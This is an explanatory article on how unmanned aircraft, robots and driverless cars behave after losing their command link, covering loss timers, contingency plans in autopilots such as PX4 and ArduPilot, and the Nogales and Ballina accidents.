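# Predicting what unmanned vehicles do when communication is lost: human factors and safety design

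## What happens when an unmanned vehicle loses contact with its operator?

Unmanned vehicles are aircraft, boats, submarines, ground robots and cars that travel with no pilot or driver aboard. An operator commands or supervises most of them remotely over a data connection. When that connection fails, the vehicle keeps acting, following either instructions its crew stored beforehand or decisions its software makes. The operator can no longer correct it and often cannot see it. Safety over the next few minutes then depends partly on how well people can predict what the vehicle will do.

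In an invented example, a survey drone is flying parallel lines over farmland at 15 metres per second, four kilometres from its operator, when her screen freezes. An air traffic controller telephones to ask where the drone will be in two minutes. It can cover 1,800 metres in that time, so if she knew only its last position and speed, she could narrow its location only to a circle of about ten square kilometres. But she also knows the survey lines, and she set the drone to wait 30 seconds after losing the signal and then fly straight home. It should therefore fly another 450 metres along its line, turn, and cover 1,350 metres of the way back. This prediction holds if the drone still has the setting she remembers and detected the loss when she did.

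### The command link and its two directions

An operator loses contact with an unmanned vehicle when the command link fails. This link carries the operator's commands to the vehicle and the vehicle's reports back. For aircraft, the international standards are in *Annex 10 — Aeronautical Telecommunications, Volume VI* (2021), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, and they apply from 26 November 2026. They require a transmitter and a receiver at each end, and allow the signal to travel through ground stations, satellites or other aircraft. A paper from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, for the 2023 World Radiocommunication Conference describes a link of many components, some working in series and some in parallel. Three components in series that each work 99% of the time give a link that works about 97% of the time. Two in parallel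 give 99.99%, but only if they fail independently, which they don't when a hill blocks both.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) calls the link to the aircraft the uplink and the link from it the downlink. Losing the uplink is quite different for the operator from losing the downlink, but *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) counts either failure as lost link.

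If only the uplink fails, the operator can still monitor the vehicle. *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, a 2015 paper by Shively, Hobbs and colleagues for an ICAO panel, describes a pilot who cannot send commands or speak on the radio through the aircraft, but who may still receive its data and hear other pilots on the frequency. If only the downlink fails, commands may still reach the vehicle, but the operator cannot see whether they did and may send a correction that is no longer needed. The vehicle may also not detect the failure. If it checks for a loss by monitoring the control station's signal, and still receives that signal, it carries on with its task while the operator, who is receiving no data, assumes that it has started its contingency plan (the instructions stored in it for a loss of contact). ICAO requires automatic monitoring in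 both the aircraft and the control station, with an alert to the pilot when transmission or reception stops at either end.

Pilots have to allow for a loss of contact before it happens. Shively and colleagues relay anecdotal reports that pilots treat each command as possibly the last one for some time. For example, turning an aircraft towards rising ground may be unsafe if a second command has to get through to turn it away again.

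### Delay, intermittent contact, silence and an absent human

A link can count as interrupted even while it still carries data. ICAO defines an interruption as any temporary state in which the link is unavailable, discontinuous, too slow or too likely to deliver corrupted data.

How much delay is acceptable depends on the task. Shively and colleagues report that lags as short as 50 milliseconds can noticeably degrade direct manual flying, and that a second or more makes it extremely difficult. Switching on the landing lights or choosing an autopilot mode can often wait for seconds or even minutes, so a delay too long for manual flying may hardly affect someone supervising a drone that follows waypoints. The supervisor's display will still be out of date, and with a two-second lag the survey drone is 30 metres ahead of its symbol on the map. In *Report of the IFATCA Representative*, written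 for the international federation of air traffic controllers, Diotalevi (2026) warned that link delay might force controllers to keep unmanned aircraft further from other traffic, especially around airports. ICAO's panel had not published final results when he wrote.

When contact is intermittent, the vehicle's response depends on how long each gap lasts. ICAO uses a loss timer, which sets how long the signal may be missing before the vehicle starts its contingency plan. (ICAO calls this period the "lost C2 Link decision time".) If adequate contact returns before the time runs out, the flight continues as normal. If it does not, the aircraft enters the lost link state, and even after the signal returns, the pilot must take some action to resume normal control. For example, if a link drops for 20 seconds in every minute, a drone with a 30-second timer that restarts at each gap never enters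 the lost link state, although its operator is out of contact for a third of the flight. With a 15-second timer, the same link triggers the contingency plan at the first gap.

In a complete loss, communication fails in both directions for longer than the timer allows. Shively and colleagues point out that if an aircraft's command link also carries the pilot's radio calls and the data for avoiding other traffic, the pilot loses control of the aircraft, its data, the voice channel to air traffic control, and access to the collision-avoidance system all at once. Some aircraft then switch their transponder, the device that answers radar, to code 7400, the signal to controllers that the link has failed.

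A vehicle can also go without commands when the link works but its operator is busy. While an operator who supervises five vehicles is dealing with one, the other four receive no commands. The effect can be much like a lost link, but the signal is still present, so the loss timer never starts. Whether the vehicle stops, waits or carries on depends on how its designers decided it should handle an unanswered request. The vehicle's reports still arrive, so someone can read them later.

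### Why contact fails

Vehicles commonly lose contact when a ridge or building blocks the signal between the antennas. Distance also weakens the signal, so ICAO marks out a "service area", where the link meets the required quality, inside a wider "coverage area", where a receiver can still pick it up. Other transmitters, including the vehicle's own payload, can interfere with the link, and someone may also jam it deliberately. Equipment and networks break down, and the failure of one shared communications facility could cut off several aircraft at once. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) also lists cyberattacks and extreme weather as causes. Crews also disconnect their own links by mistake, so ICAO wants control stations designed to prevent this.

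Ground robots have the same problems indoors and underground. *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* (2015) reports that the team several times found its robot, TIM, out of energy or unable to communicate with its ground staff. The paper cites as a warning the robot Quince, which was abandoned inside a reactor building at Fukushima.

An operator who knows why contact was lost can better predict whether it will return. A drone behind a ridge will probably regain contact when it flies out the other side, but one with a dead transmitter will not. Shively and colleagues note that the pilot may need to diagnose the cause to respond properly, but they leave open whether pilots should be expected to do this, and with what information.

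### What the operator still has to go on

Human-factors researchers describe what the operator has lost in terms of situation awareness. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review, describes Mica Endsley's three-level model as the dominant account. The first level is perception, which means detecting the relevant facts. The second is comprehension, which means combining those facts into an understanding of the present situation, and the third is projection, which means anticipating what comes next.

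Remote operators are poorly placed at the first level even on a good day. They perceive the vehicle's surroundings through its sensors, as *Still Not Solved*, a 2022 review of remote-control interfaces, points out, and have to process a large amount of that data in real time. A complete loss of the link stops the supply. Comprehension doesn't vanish at once, but it rests on the last report and goes stale at 15 metres per second. What remains is projection, and it now has to do all the work. (This is the full case. An operator who has lost only the uplink still perceives, and one who has lost both directions may get a radar position from a controller or simply see the drone out of the window.)

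An operator projects what the vehicle will do from her mental model, a working idea of how it behaves and why. The survey operator's model includes the flight lines, the 30-second timer and the straight run home. While the link works, each new report gives her a chance to notice that the model is wrong, though she may still miss it. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) discusses the 2018 collision between the *Helge Ingstad* and the tanker *Sola TS*, and suggests that the *Helge Ingstad*'s bridge team had settled on a wrong mental model and looked for information that confirmed it. That team was aboard, with the evidence in front of them. An operator who has lost the link receives no new evidence that could correct her model.

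When the signal returns, the screen immediately shows the operator where the vehicle is, but the operator still has to find out what it did while contact was lost. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* calls for research into logs that would let operators review, adjust or override the decisions the vehicle made during that time.

### Predictability and reliability

Reliability is the probability that a vehicle or a link does what its designers intended for a stated time or distance. Predictability is how accurately a given person, with the information that person has, can say what the vehicle will do next. People run the two together easily, because a machine that always works is usually easy to predict. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) reduces predictability to the question "what will the system do?" and separates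 it from reliability on the ground that a failure can itself be predictable. The survey drone, having lost its link, could end up in any of four situations:

| | Its operator expected this | Its operator did not expect this |
|---|---|---|
| **The drone does what its designers intended** | It waits 30 seconds, turns and flies straight home. | It gets home, but climbs to 120 metres first, because a colleague raised the return height last week. |
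| **The drone fails** | Its worn battery gives out in a headwind, as it did on the last two windy days, and it comes down near the same hedge. | Its compass fails and it flies off to the north-east. |

The case in the top right-hand cell is easy to overlook because nothing broke. But the drone may climb through a height that the operator has just told the controller it will avoid. Surprise can also do harm more gradually. The abstract of *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* describes operators who, surprised by a robot's own decisions, lose trust in it and end up controlling every detail, so they lose the benefit of its autonomy.

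A vehicle's reliability can differ widely from its predictability, as two invented examples show. Suppose the drone carries out its contingency plan correctly on 99 of every 100 lost links, but two operators who prefer different return heights share it, and half the time the one on duty has the wrong height in mind. The drone is 99% reliable, but she predicts its height correctly only about half the time. Now suppose a ground robot should retrace its path when the signal drops, but a software fault always makes it stop dead. Anyone who has watched this happen twice can predict exactly where the robot will be, even though its reliability at retracing its path is zero.

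### Who has to make the prediction

Under the FAA's definition of lost link, an aircraft that loses contact performs "a predictable or planned maneuver", but a planned maneuver is predictable only to people who know the plan.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) measures a robot's predictability by counting the ways the observer thinks it could finish its plan, given the part it has already carried out. The fewer the possible completions, the higher the score. Behaviour can therefore fit a plan the observer expects and still be hard to predict. For example, a drone flying north may fit five expected plans, so the observer can't tell which one it is following. Normally the count falls as the robot moves, because each step rules out some completions. When the link is lost, the drone keeps carrying out its plan, but the operator has seen only the part up to the last report, so the number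 of completions she must consider stays the same.

Another approach is to measure what a particular person expects. Many computational treatments assume that the observer and the robot weigh the costs of a task in the same way. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) instead proposes collecting motions that a person would choose or endorse as evidence of what that person would find predictable. Motions that the person interrupts to correct count as evidence of what they would not find predictable. Nobody can correct a vehicle that is out of contact, so the evidence has to be collected before the link is lost.

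On either approach, the same drone gets a different score from each person who has to deal with it. The operator knows the plan but cannot see the drone, while the controller often has a radar track and a code 7400 but no plan, unless somebody has passed it on. In earlier FAA research that Thompson and colleagues summarise, controllers wanted to know where the aircraft would go, how soon it would manoeuvre, and what would happen if the link never came back. Shively and colleagues thought flight plans would probably need to include the lost link programming so that neither pilot nor controller was surprised. The two don't need identical information. Josten describes teams whose members hold different information that is compatible enough for them to coordinate, and a pilot and controller could be such a team for as long as they can telephone each other.

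People outside the operation have less information. A farmer under the survey drone can see it clearly but doesn't know that its link is down or that it is about to turn, because the lost-link code, 7400, appears on radar screens the farmer can't see. Rescue crews may have to work right beside a vehicle. Firefighters who find a driverless car stopped across a lane need to know whether it will move while they are in front of it. The remote operator may know the rules the car follows, but if the link is down, she may not know that the firefighters are there.

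## What does a vehicle do by itself once contact is lost?

A vehicle that loses contact normally follows a sequence that its designers and crew set up beforehand. A timer runs, then a contingency plan starts and continues until someone takes control again or the mission ends. The plan usually depends on what the vehicle was doing when the signal stopped and how much energy it had left, so the same vehicle can end up in quite different places.

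### From the last signal to the end of the flight

A link often deteriorates before it is lost completely. In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA simulation study, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues compare this to a phone call breaking up as a train enters a tunnel. They also describe what large aircraft do after the loss, using a scheme that the firm Cavan Solutions drew up for the FAA. Once the loss timer has expired and the aircraft has switched its transponder to code 7400, it generally keeps to its current route for a set period, so that controllers and other pilots have time to notice and make room. It then starts the main part of its plan, such as diverting to another airport or holding over a fixed point. If contact returns, the event ends only when the pilot and the controller have agreed how to get the aircraft back onto its flight plan.

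Small drones go through a similar sequence, but the pause is mainly there to give the operator a chance to notice and override the drone's response. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, describes a hold of a set number of seconds before most contingency actions.

Suppose the survey drone loses contact while flying at its usual 15 metres per second, 80 metres up and four kilometres from home, along a line at right angles to the direction of home. After its 30-second wait, it turns for home and arrives overhead about 298 seconds after the last signal. It then descends at two metres per second and lands at about 340 seconds.

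All of this assumes an automatic survey and plenty of battery. Suppose the drone also has a one-second timer for its hand controller, followed by a ten-second hover, and two battery rules: it returns when it has only just enough charge to get home, and lands on the spot at an emergency level. The controller's question, where will it be in two minutes, now has five answers:

| When the signal stops | First 30 seconds | Two minutes after the loss |
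|---|---|---|
| Automatic survey, ample battery | Flies 450 m along its line | 1,350 m into the trip home |
| Automatic survey, set to ignore link loss | Flies 450 m along its line | Still surveying, 1,800 m further along its route |
| Manual flight at full speed | Flies 15 m, hovers for 10 s, turns for home | 1,635 m into the trip home |
| Automatic survey, just enough battery to get home after 12 s | Flies 180 m, turns for home | 1,620 m into the trip home |
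| Automatic survey, battery at emergency level after 20 s | Flies 300 m, starts to descend | On the ground in a field since 60 s |

Real autopilots make all of these distinctions. PX4 has separate timers for the hand controller and the data link, and crews can exempt particular flight modes from either. When two problems call for different actions, PX4 takes the more severe one, so a battery rule to land overrides a link rule to return. Its recommended battery setting compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, plus a margin. But if nobody has entered the battery's capacity, the software may have no estimate of remaining time, in which case the rule never triggers and the crew gets no warning from it. According to *GCS Failsafe*, from the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, a copter stops its motors immediately if it loses its ground station in one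 of two basic manual modes with the throttle at minimum.

On small drones too, the operator may have to act to regain control after the signal returns. An ArduPilot copter that has started flying home keeps doing so after it reconnects. If the mode switch is still set to the mode the operator was using before, she has to move it to another position and back. If the operator of a fixed-wing aircraft moves the mode switch during the outage, the aircraft enters the new mode when the signal returns, according to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*. An operator who tries several switches while her screen is frozen may therefore give a command that takes effect minutes later.

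### How long the loss timer should run

A short timer reacts to dropouts that would have ended harmlessly. A long one leaves the vehicle following a command that nobody can correct. To put rough numbers on this, suppose the survey drone has 20 dropouts per flight, averaging five seconds each, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution. The share lasting longer than *T* seconds is then e^(−*T*/5). With a 5-second timer, 37% of dropouts trigger the contingency plan, or about seven per flight. With a 30-second timer the figure is 0.25%, or about one flight in 20, but the drone covers 450 metres on its old command instead of 75. A 60-second timer doubles that distance again to prevent a false alarm that was already rare. (Real dropouts are less tidy. A ridge blocks the signal for as long as the drone takes to pass it.)

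The time a vehicle waits before reacting to a lost link varies a good deal. ArduPilot's copter and ground-vehicle software waits five seconds by default after losing contact with the ground station. The drone manufacturer DeltaQuad's manual page, *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, gives a default of 60 seconds. Sakakeeny and colleagues report that a 2020 ICAO working paper proposed 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere. The cargo aircraft they simulated cruises at 160 knots and would travel almost 11 nautical miles in 240 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a draft that copies ICAO's new standard, sets no number but requires the timer to suit the airspace.

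The right length also depends on the last command. A vehicle may be able to follow a route of waypoints safely for many minutes, but continuing to act on a stick pushed forward may become unsafe within two seconds. PX4's manual says that the hand-controller timer must be short because the vehicle keeps flying on the last stick position until the timer expires. For long-range flights, the manual suggests lengthening the separate hold that follows, so that brief losses don't send the drone home. ArduPilot's fixed-wing software also uses two timers. When the shorter one expires, an aircraft under manual control starts to circle by default, and it flies home only if the loss outlasts the longer one. If the signal returns while the aircraft is circling, it resumes its previous mode.

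Two timers ease the trade-off considerably, because the vehicle can drop a stale command quickly without abandoning its mission. However, the vehicle then pauses wherever it happens to be. This hardly matters over farmland, but an aircraft that starts circling on the approach to an airport obstructs other traffic.

### What each contingency behaviour assumes

A vehicle that continues its mission after losing contact relies on its stored route staying safe without supervision. Anyone who has the route can easily predict this behaviour, provided the aircraft is still flying that route. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively simulated several procedures then in use for large unmanned aircraft. In one, the aircraft keeps its programmed course but returns to its programmed altitude a minute after losing contact. The pilot in their scenario had earlier asked for a different altitude,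 so continuing the mission undid that change.

Continuing to a landing is more complicated. In 2023, the US standards body RTCA published guidance for aircraft that lose contact while arriving at an airport. The aircraft should fly to the last point the controller cleared it to, finish the published arrival route if it is already on one, go to the start of the published approach, and land. Sakakeeny and colleagues tested this by simulating flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport through recorded traffic from one morning in 2022. For flights from Shreveport, the procedure led directly over Dallas–Fort Worth International, and the median flight came within five nautical miles and 1,000 feet of eight other aircraft. When the researchers routed the same flights around the busy area, the median fell to four. Because the recorded aircraft could not move aside, these figures count aircraft that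 someone would have had to deal with, not near-collisions. Still, a straight route may be a poor choice for an aircraft that controllers cannot instruct, even though they can easily predict its path.

Holding position makes sense if contact is likely to return soon and the vehicle can wait. A multicopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles, and both use up energy they may need to get home. A ground robot stops and can wait for hours. ArduPilot's *Failsafes* lists holding as one of the responses in the project's Rover software, which runs boats as well as ground vehicles. But a boat has to keep steering to hold position, because with its motors off, a current of half a metre per second would carry it 300 metres in ten minutes.

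Returning home depends on the vehicle having a known position, a clear path, enough energy and a home that is still safe to land at. An ArduPilot copter without a usable satellite position lands where it is. Even when all these conditions are met, the timing of the turn matters. Fern and colleagues included two versions of the same return to base in their simulation. The aircraft turned one minute after losing contact in one version and eight minutes after in the other. At the simulated aircraft's speed of 110 knots, the turns are almost 13 nautical miles apart.

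Retracing the path assumes that the route in is still open, but it doesn't require a clear straight line home. This suits a robot in a building, where a straight line home would run through walls, and it takes the robot back towards places where the signal worked. Retracing needs a recorded path, so ArduPilot's version, SmartRTL, has a fallback. If SmartRTL is unavailable, a ground vehicle heads directly home or stops, depending on the setting, and an observer who expects it to retrace its path may look in the wrong place.

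A vehicle can also try to restore the link by climbing, turning or moving into the open. ArduPilot's fixed-wing aircraft do this in a limited way when they circle, because turning points the antenna in different directions. These maneuvers can help if the vehicle's position or orientation caused the loss, but not if the operator's transmitter has failed.

An immediate landing requires the least navigation, but it is suitable only if the surface below is, which rules out a lake or a motorway. Ending the flight is more drastic and makes sense only if a crash there would do less harm than flying on. In PX4, this can be done by disarming, which stops the motors, or by flight termination, which moves the controls to preset positions and can release a parachute. Crews may reserve termination for an aircraft that is about to leave its permitted area.

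### Road vehicles and the minimal risk condition

A car that loses contact cannot hover, and it may no longer be able to drive home safely through traffic. Standards for automated driving therefore aim for a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) paraphrases the definition in the engineering standard SAE J3016 as basically where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The Center considers the term ambiguous. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition and explicitly includes remotely operated vehicles.

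How soon a car has to stop after losing contact depends on who is driving. If a remote driver is steering, the car has to stop within seconds. A car that drives itself may need the link only for remote assistance, which the industry consortium AVSC (2023) describes as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control. Such a car can keep driving on an open road without the link. But if it meets a situation it wasn't designed to handle, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, and its request for help goes unanswered, it has to reach a minimal risk condition on its own.

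It is easier to predict that the car will stop than where it will stop. In BSI's examples, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. On a bend, these end in different places because a car that brakes in a straight line leaves its lane.

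A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The UN text calls the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking space. A car stopped in the lane outside a fire station would meet this description. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on what manufacturers must report, notes that the regulation neither defines an unsafe stopping place nor requires a report when a car reaches its stopped state in one.

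### Do robots do better by searching for the signal?

Vehicles that work in teams can also restore contact with each other. In *When Good Comms Go Bad* (2004), Ulam and Arkin tested four ways for ground robots to do this. A robot could probe (head for nearby open space), retrace its path, climb the nearest slope, or go to the last known position of its nearest teammate.

The researchers simulated robots crossing two urban military training sites, Quantico and Fort Benning, from west to east, with extra hills added by hand. They ran each combination of behaviours 20 times at each site. They measured the percentage of robots that reached their goals, the area the team covered, and the time from detecting a break until the whole network was stable again. In control runs, the robots carried on without responding to the loss. For teams of four, the researchers also varied which robots responded: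 every robot, only the one that was cut off, or that robot and the one nearest the break.

| Behaviour | Two robots: reached goal | Two robots: time steps to recover | Four robots, all respond: reached goal | Four robots, only the cut-off one responds: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on (control) | 95% | 140 | 79% | 79% |
| Go to nearest teammate | 98% | 69 | 80% | 76% |
| Retrace path | 34% | 80 | 0% | 32% |
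| Probe open space | 25% | 362 | 10% | 79% |
| Climb | 46% | 474 | 10% | 67% |

Going to the nearest teammate was the best general response, and in pairs it restored contact in half the time of the control runs. But it barely changed how many robots finished, and the difference is within the margin of error. This is partly because the robots could reach their goals without communicating. Carrying on without contact would have done more harm to a team whose members needed each other's data.

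Robots that retraced their paths could get stuck in a loop. Two robots would pass on opposite sides of a building, lose contact, back up until they regained it, then set off again and lose contact at the same spot. Because this could repeat indefinitely, retracing could leave every robot in a team of four short of its goal, even though it restored contact quickly. Going to a teammate avoided the loop because it put both robots on the same side of the building.

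Ulam and Arkin pooled the results from the two sites, so they give no success rate for each kind of terrain, but they do link failures to terrain. Climbing did nothing on flat ground, and probing gave a robot no useful direction without nearby obstacles to steer it. Still, pairs in which both robots probed covered nearly three times the area of the control pairs. The researchers also tried every behaviour except climbing on two real robots at Georgia Tech, and reported that early results were consistent with the simulation.

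### When software on board chooses the response

Because no single behaviour suited every failure, Ulam and Arkin added a program that chose between them. It compared the robot's surroundings with the conditions that each behaviour needed. If several behaviours fitted, it picked the one with the best record so far. It switched to another if a behaviour ran too long, and could choose again if a steep slope suddenly appeared. When only the cut-off robot responded, teams of four using this program completed significantly more of their missions than the control teams or any fixed combination.

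The same program makes the robot harder to predict, because an observer would need to know the terrain around it, how long its current attempt had lasted and how well each behaviour had worked before. Two identical robots in the same street could behave differently because one had failed at climbing earlier.

Current proposals have the vehicle make more decisions itself. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), begin with a May 2026 light show in Sydney, where almost 90 of about a thousand drones fell into the harbour in a failure blamed on radio interference. They argue that an autonomous aircraft in an emergency has to identify possible landing places and the people and buildings near them, choose the lowest-risk option, and reach it, perhaps with a fault or in bad weather. The safest site may not be the closest, and the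 information may be incomplete or changing. They are writing about emergencies in general, but an aircraft that has lost its link must make the same choices without human approval.

Suppose the survey drone had a planner of this kind, which weighs flying home against landing in a stubble field 300 metres away. It scores a crash on the way home as 100 and the inconvenience of landing in the field as 5, so it flies home only if it estimates the chance of running out of battery at below 5%. In a light headwind it estimates 3% and flies home. If the wind picks up slightly, the estimate rises to 8% and it lands in the field. The operator may know this rule perfectly and still predict the wrong action, because the rule depends on a wind measurement that stopped reaching her when the link failed. If the drone followed a fixed script, she would mainly need to remember its settings and last reported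 state.

If engineers train a neural network on thousands of simulated emergencies, it may contain no fixed rule, such as a 5% threshold, for the operator to learn. The engineers can run the network on many cases and record what it does, but a real loss of contact may combine wind, battery level and terrain in a way that none of those cases covered.

Sakakeeny and colleagues list three aims for a lost link procedure: it should be predictable to other people, work in a variety of situations, and get the aircraft down safely even if something unexpected happens, such as a change in the weather. A fixed script mainly serves the first aim, while on-board decision-making mainly serves the other two. Regulators and designers have to judge whether giving up some predictability for adaptability makes flying safer overall.

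Ordinary autopilots already mix the two approaches. In the version of PX4 now in development, a returning drone plans its route around forbidden areas its crew has drawn, so it may not fly straight home. The same version lets crews set an inner boundary at which the drone stops and holds, and an outer one at which it ends the flight. The gap between them has to be at least the stopping distance, *v*²/2*a* for a multicopter, plus an allowance for wind and position error. At 15 metres per second and a braking rate of three metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 37.5 metres. An operator who cannot tell which way the drone will turn can still tell the controller which boundary it should stay inside, provided that the drone's position estimate and the boundary settings are correct.

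## Why have operators and air traffic controllers predicted it wrongly?

In the best-documented accidents, people mispredicted aircraft that could only follow a short set of stored instructions and could not choose their own landing sites. One crashed near Nogales in 2006, another disappeared near Ballina in 2016, and a third overheated its wiring at Mount Disappointment a month later. The predictions were wrong because people had different instructions in mind, or because a fault stopped the aircraft from following the stored ones.

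### The Predator B crash near Nogales

Shortly before four in the morning on 25 April 2006, a Predator B crashed about ten nautical miles north-west of the airport at Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The Predator B is a turboprop aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, a maximum weight of 10,000 pounds and fuel for more than 30 hours. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned this one, and an employee of its manufacturer was flying it from Libby Army Airfield to watch the border. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA and a companion letter to CBP.

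The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control of the aircraft to the camera console, as the design allowed. But one lever's function depended on which console controlled the aircraft. On the controlling console, pushing the lever forward kept the engine's fuel valve open, and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the lever set the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle. A checklist required the pilot to match the levers before transferring control. He did not consult it, so the transfer cut off the engine's fuel.

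The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height, but not why. The camera console did not normally show engine data on its main display, and every fault set off the same warning tone. He also found it hard to tell whether this console had frozen too, though it had not. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Instead, he started a procedure that sent the aircraft onto its lost link route.

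By then the aircraft was running on its battery. To save power, it had automatically shut down several systems, including its satellite link and transponder. It began to fly the stored route, but without an engine it sank too low for the direct radio link to reach it, and the pilot could not regain contact.

Controllers at the Albuquerque centre lost the transponder signal at about 03:33. For the next six minutes they received occasional plain radar echoes, which carry no identity or altitude. These stopped at about 03:39, as the aircraft descended below the protected airspace between 14,000 and 16,000 feet. About a minute later the pilot told the controllers that he had lost the link, and at about 03:50 the aircraft hit the ground.

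The controllers' supervisor expected the aircraft to fly back to Libby by itself and the pilot to report the landing about 45 minutes after the link failed. When 45 minutes passed without a call, the supervisor did not know how to handle the situation. By then the aircraft had been on the ground for roughly half an hour. The controllers did not know where it was for nearly three hours, and they never issued the alert notice that starts a wide search for a missing aircraft. With a working engine, a Predator B could have flown about 600 nautical miles in that time.

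### Four versions of the route

The supervisor had reason to expect the aircraft to return to the airport it left from, because it had done so after earlier lost links. In some of those cases, the controllers learned that it was back only when the pilot told them. But the FAA's authorisation for the flights described a different route, and CBP had stored another one in the aircraft.

| | Route after a lost link |
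|---|---|
| **What the controllers expected** | Back to Libby Army Airfield |
| **What the FAA had authorised** | To a set location, holding there until the link returned |
| **What CBP had stored** | A loop of set positions and altitudes, with no return to Libby |
| **What the aircraft did** | Began the stored route without engine power and glided into the ground |

CBP routinely changed the five-ton aircraft's lost link route without updating the authorisation or telling the controllers. In the survey drone's case, a colleague had made the same mistake by raising the return height without mentioning it. But an up-to-date authorisation might not have helped much, because the controllers were not familiar with the existing one. The authorisation also required the pilot to tell them what the aircraft would do after a lost link. The pilot did not, and the controller did not ask, although the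 NTSB thought he should have.

If the controller had asked, he might have received a wrong answer. The NTSB found the stored route so complex that pilots did not know which way the aircraft would fly first. Pilots also misunderstood the lost link altitude setting. One pilot set it for the take-off area and did not raise it after flying to an area that needed a higher one. If the link had then failed, the aircraft could have dropped below its protected airspace. It would also have flown lower, where the pilot had less chance of regaining the radio link.

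Reasoning from past cases, as the supervisor did, is sensible in many settings. Suppose the controllers had seen five lost links, all of which ended with a return to Libby. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for the chance that an unbroken run will continue, gives (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86%, for another return. But the formula applies only if the same process produces every case, and CBP had changed the route, so the five earlier flights were evidence about a plan no longer in the aircraft. The controllers could not have noticed the change by watching normal flights, because the stored route has no effect until the link fails.

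### Why nobody noticed the mistake

With a working transponder, the controllers could have seen that the aircraft was not heading for Libby. But the engine failure shut down the transponder as well as the satellite link. Treating these failures as independent can badly understate the risk of losing both. Suppose the link fails on one flight in 100 and the transponder on one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on one flight in 100,000. But if half of the transponder failures come from engine failures that also cut the link, both happen on at least one flight in 2,000, 50 times as often.

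The controllers' one other possible source for the missing altitude was the Western Area Defense Sector, an Air National Guard unit with radar that could measure height. The NTSB thought the unit might have supplied the altitude if CBP or the FAA had involved it promptly.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the skipped checklist and the absence of a flight instructor, not to the wrong prediction. CBP's approval for this pilot had required an instructor to be present. But the prediction affected what people did afterwards. The controller considered the situation an emergency, but he had never declared one in his career and left the decision to the supervisor, who was waiting for the aircraft to land. As a result, nobody warned neighbouring control centres or nearby pilots that an aircraft was missing.

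Even if the controllers had known the stored route, they would probably have misjudged the aircraft's height, because they did not know that its engine had stopped. But they could have searched along that route.

### The Ballina drone and its home in the Coral Sea

At Ballina, on the coast of New South Wales, a drone followed its stored plan, but the plan contained a wrong location. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) describes the test flight on 27 September 2016. The pilot had been flying the Vapor 55, a 25-kilogram helicopter drone, by hand along a beach for about seven minutes when the data link failed. The drone switched to its home mode and set off for its stored home point. The pilot had meant the home point to be at the beach, but the stored coordinates were in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 km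 to the north.

The ATSB gives two different figures for the loss timer. In its narrative, the aircraft switched to home mode 30 seconds after the link failed, but in its description of the system, the ATSB says the timer is two seconds in manual flight and applies that figure to this accident. Anyone who uses the case to judge how long a pilot has to react should allow for both figures.

The mistake came from how the pilot had set up the map. To match an aerial image to real coordinates, the pilot entered the latitude and longitude of two markers, one to the north-west of the flying area and one to the south-east. The software defaulted to northern latitudes, and users could not change this. The north-western marker was correct, but the south-eastern one wrongly had a northern latitude.

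As a result, the software treated a picture of one beach as if it ran from about 29 degrees south at the upper marker to about 29 degrees north at the lower one, a span of 58 degrees. An icon a fifth of the way down would get a latitude of about 17 degrees south (29 − 0.2 × 58), close to the 17.2 degrees south that the ATSB found for the home point. Icons more than halfway down would get a northern latitude, as four of the waypoints did.

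The pilot said that they and an observer had checked the latitude and longitude of every waypoint before the flight. The icons would have looked right on the map because they were over the correct parts of the beach. Another tab in the software showed the planned distance and time, which could have revealed the error, but the operating company's pre-flight procedures did not include checking that tab. The manufacturer's procedures called for verifying the home point but, according to the operating company, did not explain how.

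Seven minutes of normal flying could not reveal the mistake either, because the drone had its correct starting position from GPS and did not use the stored points while the pilot flew by hand. It first used the home point when the link failed.

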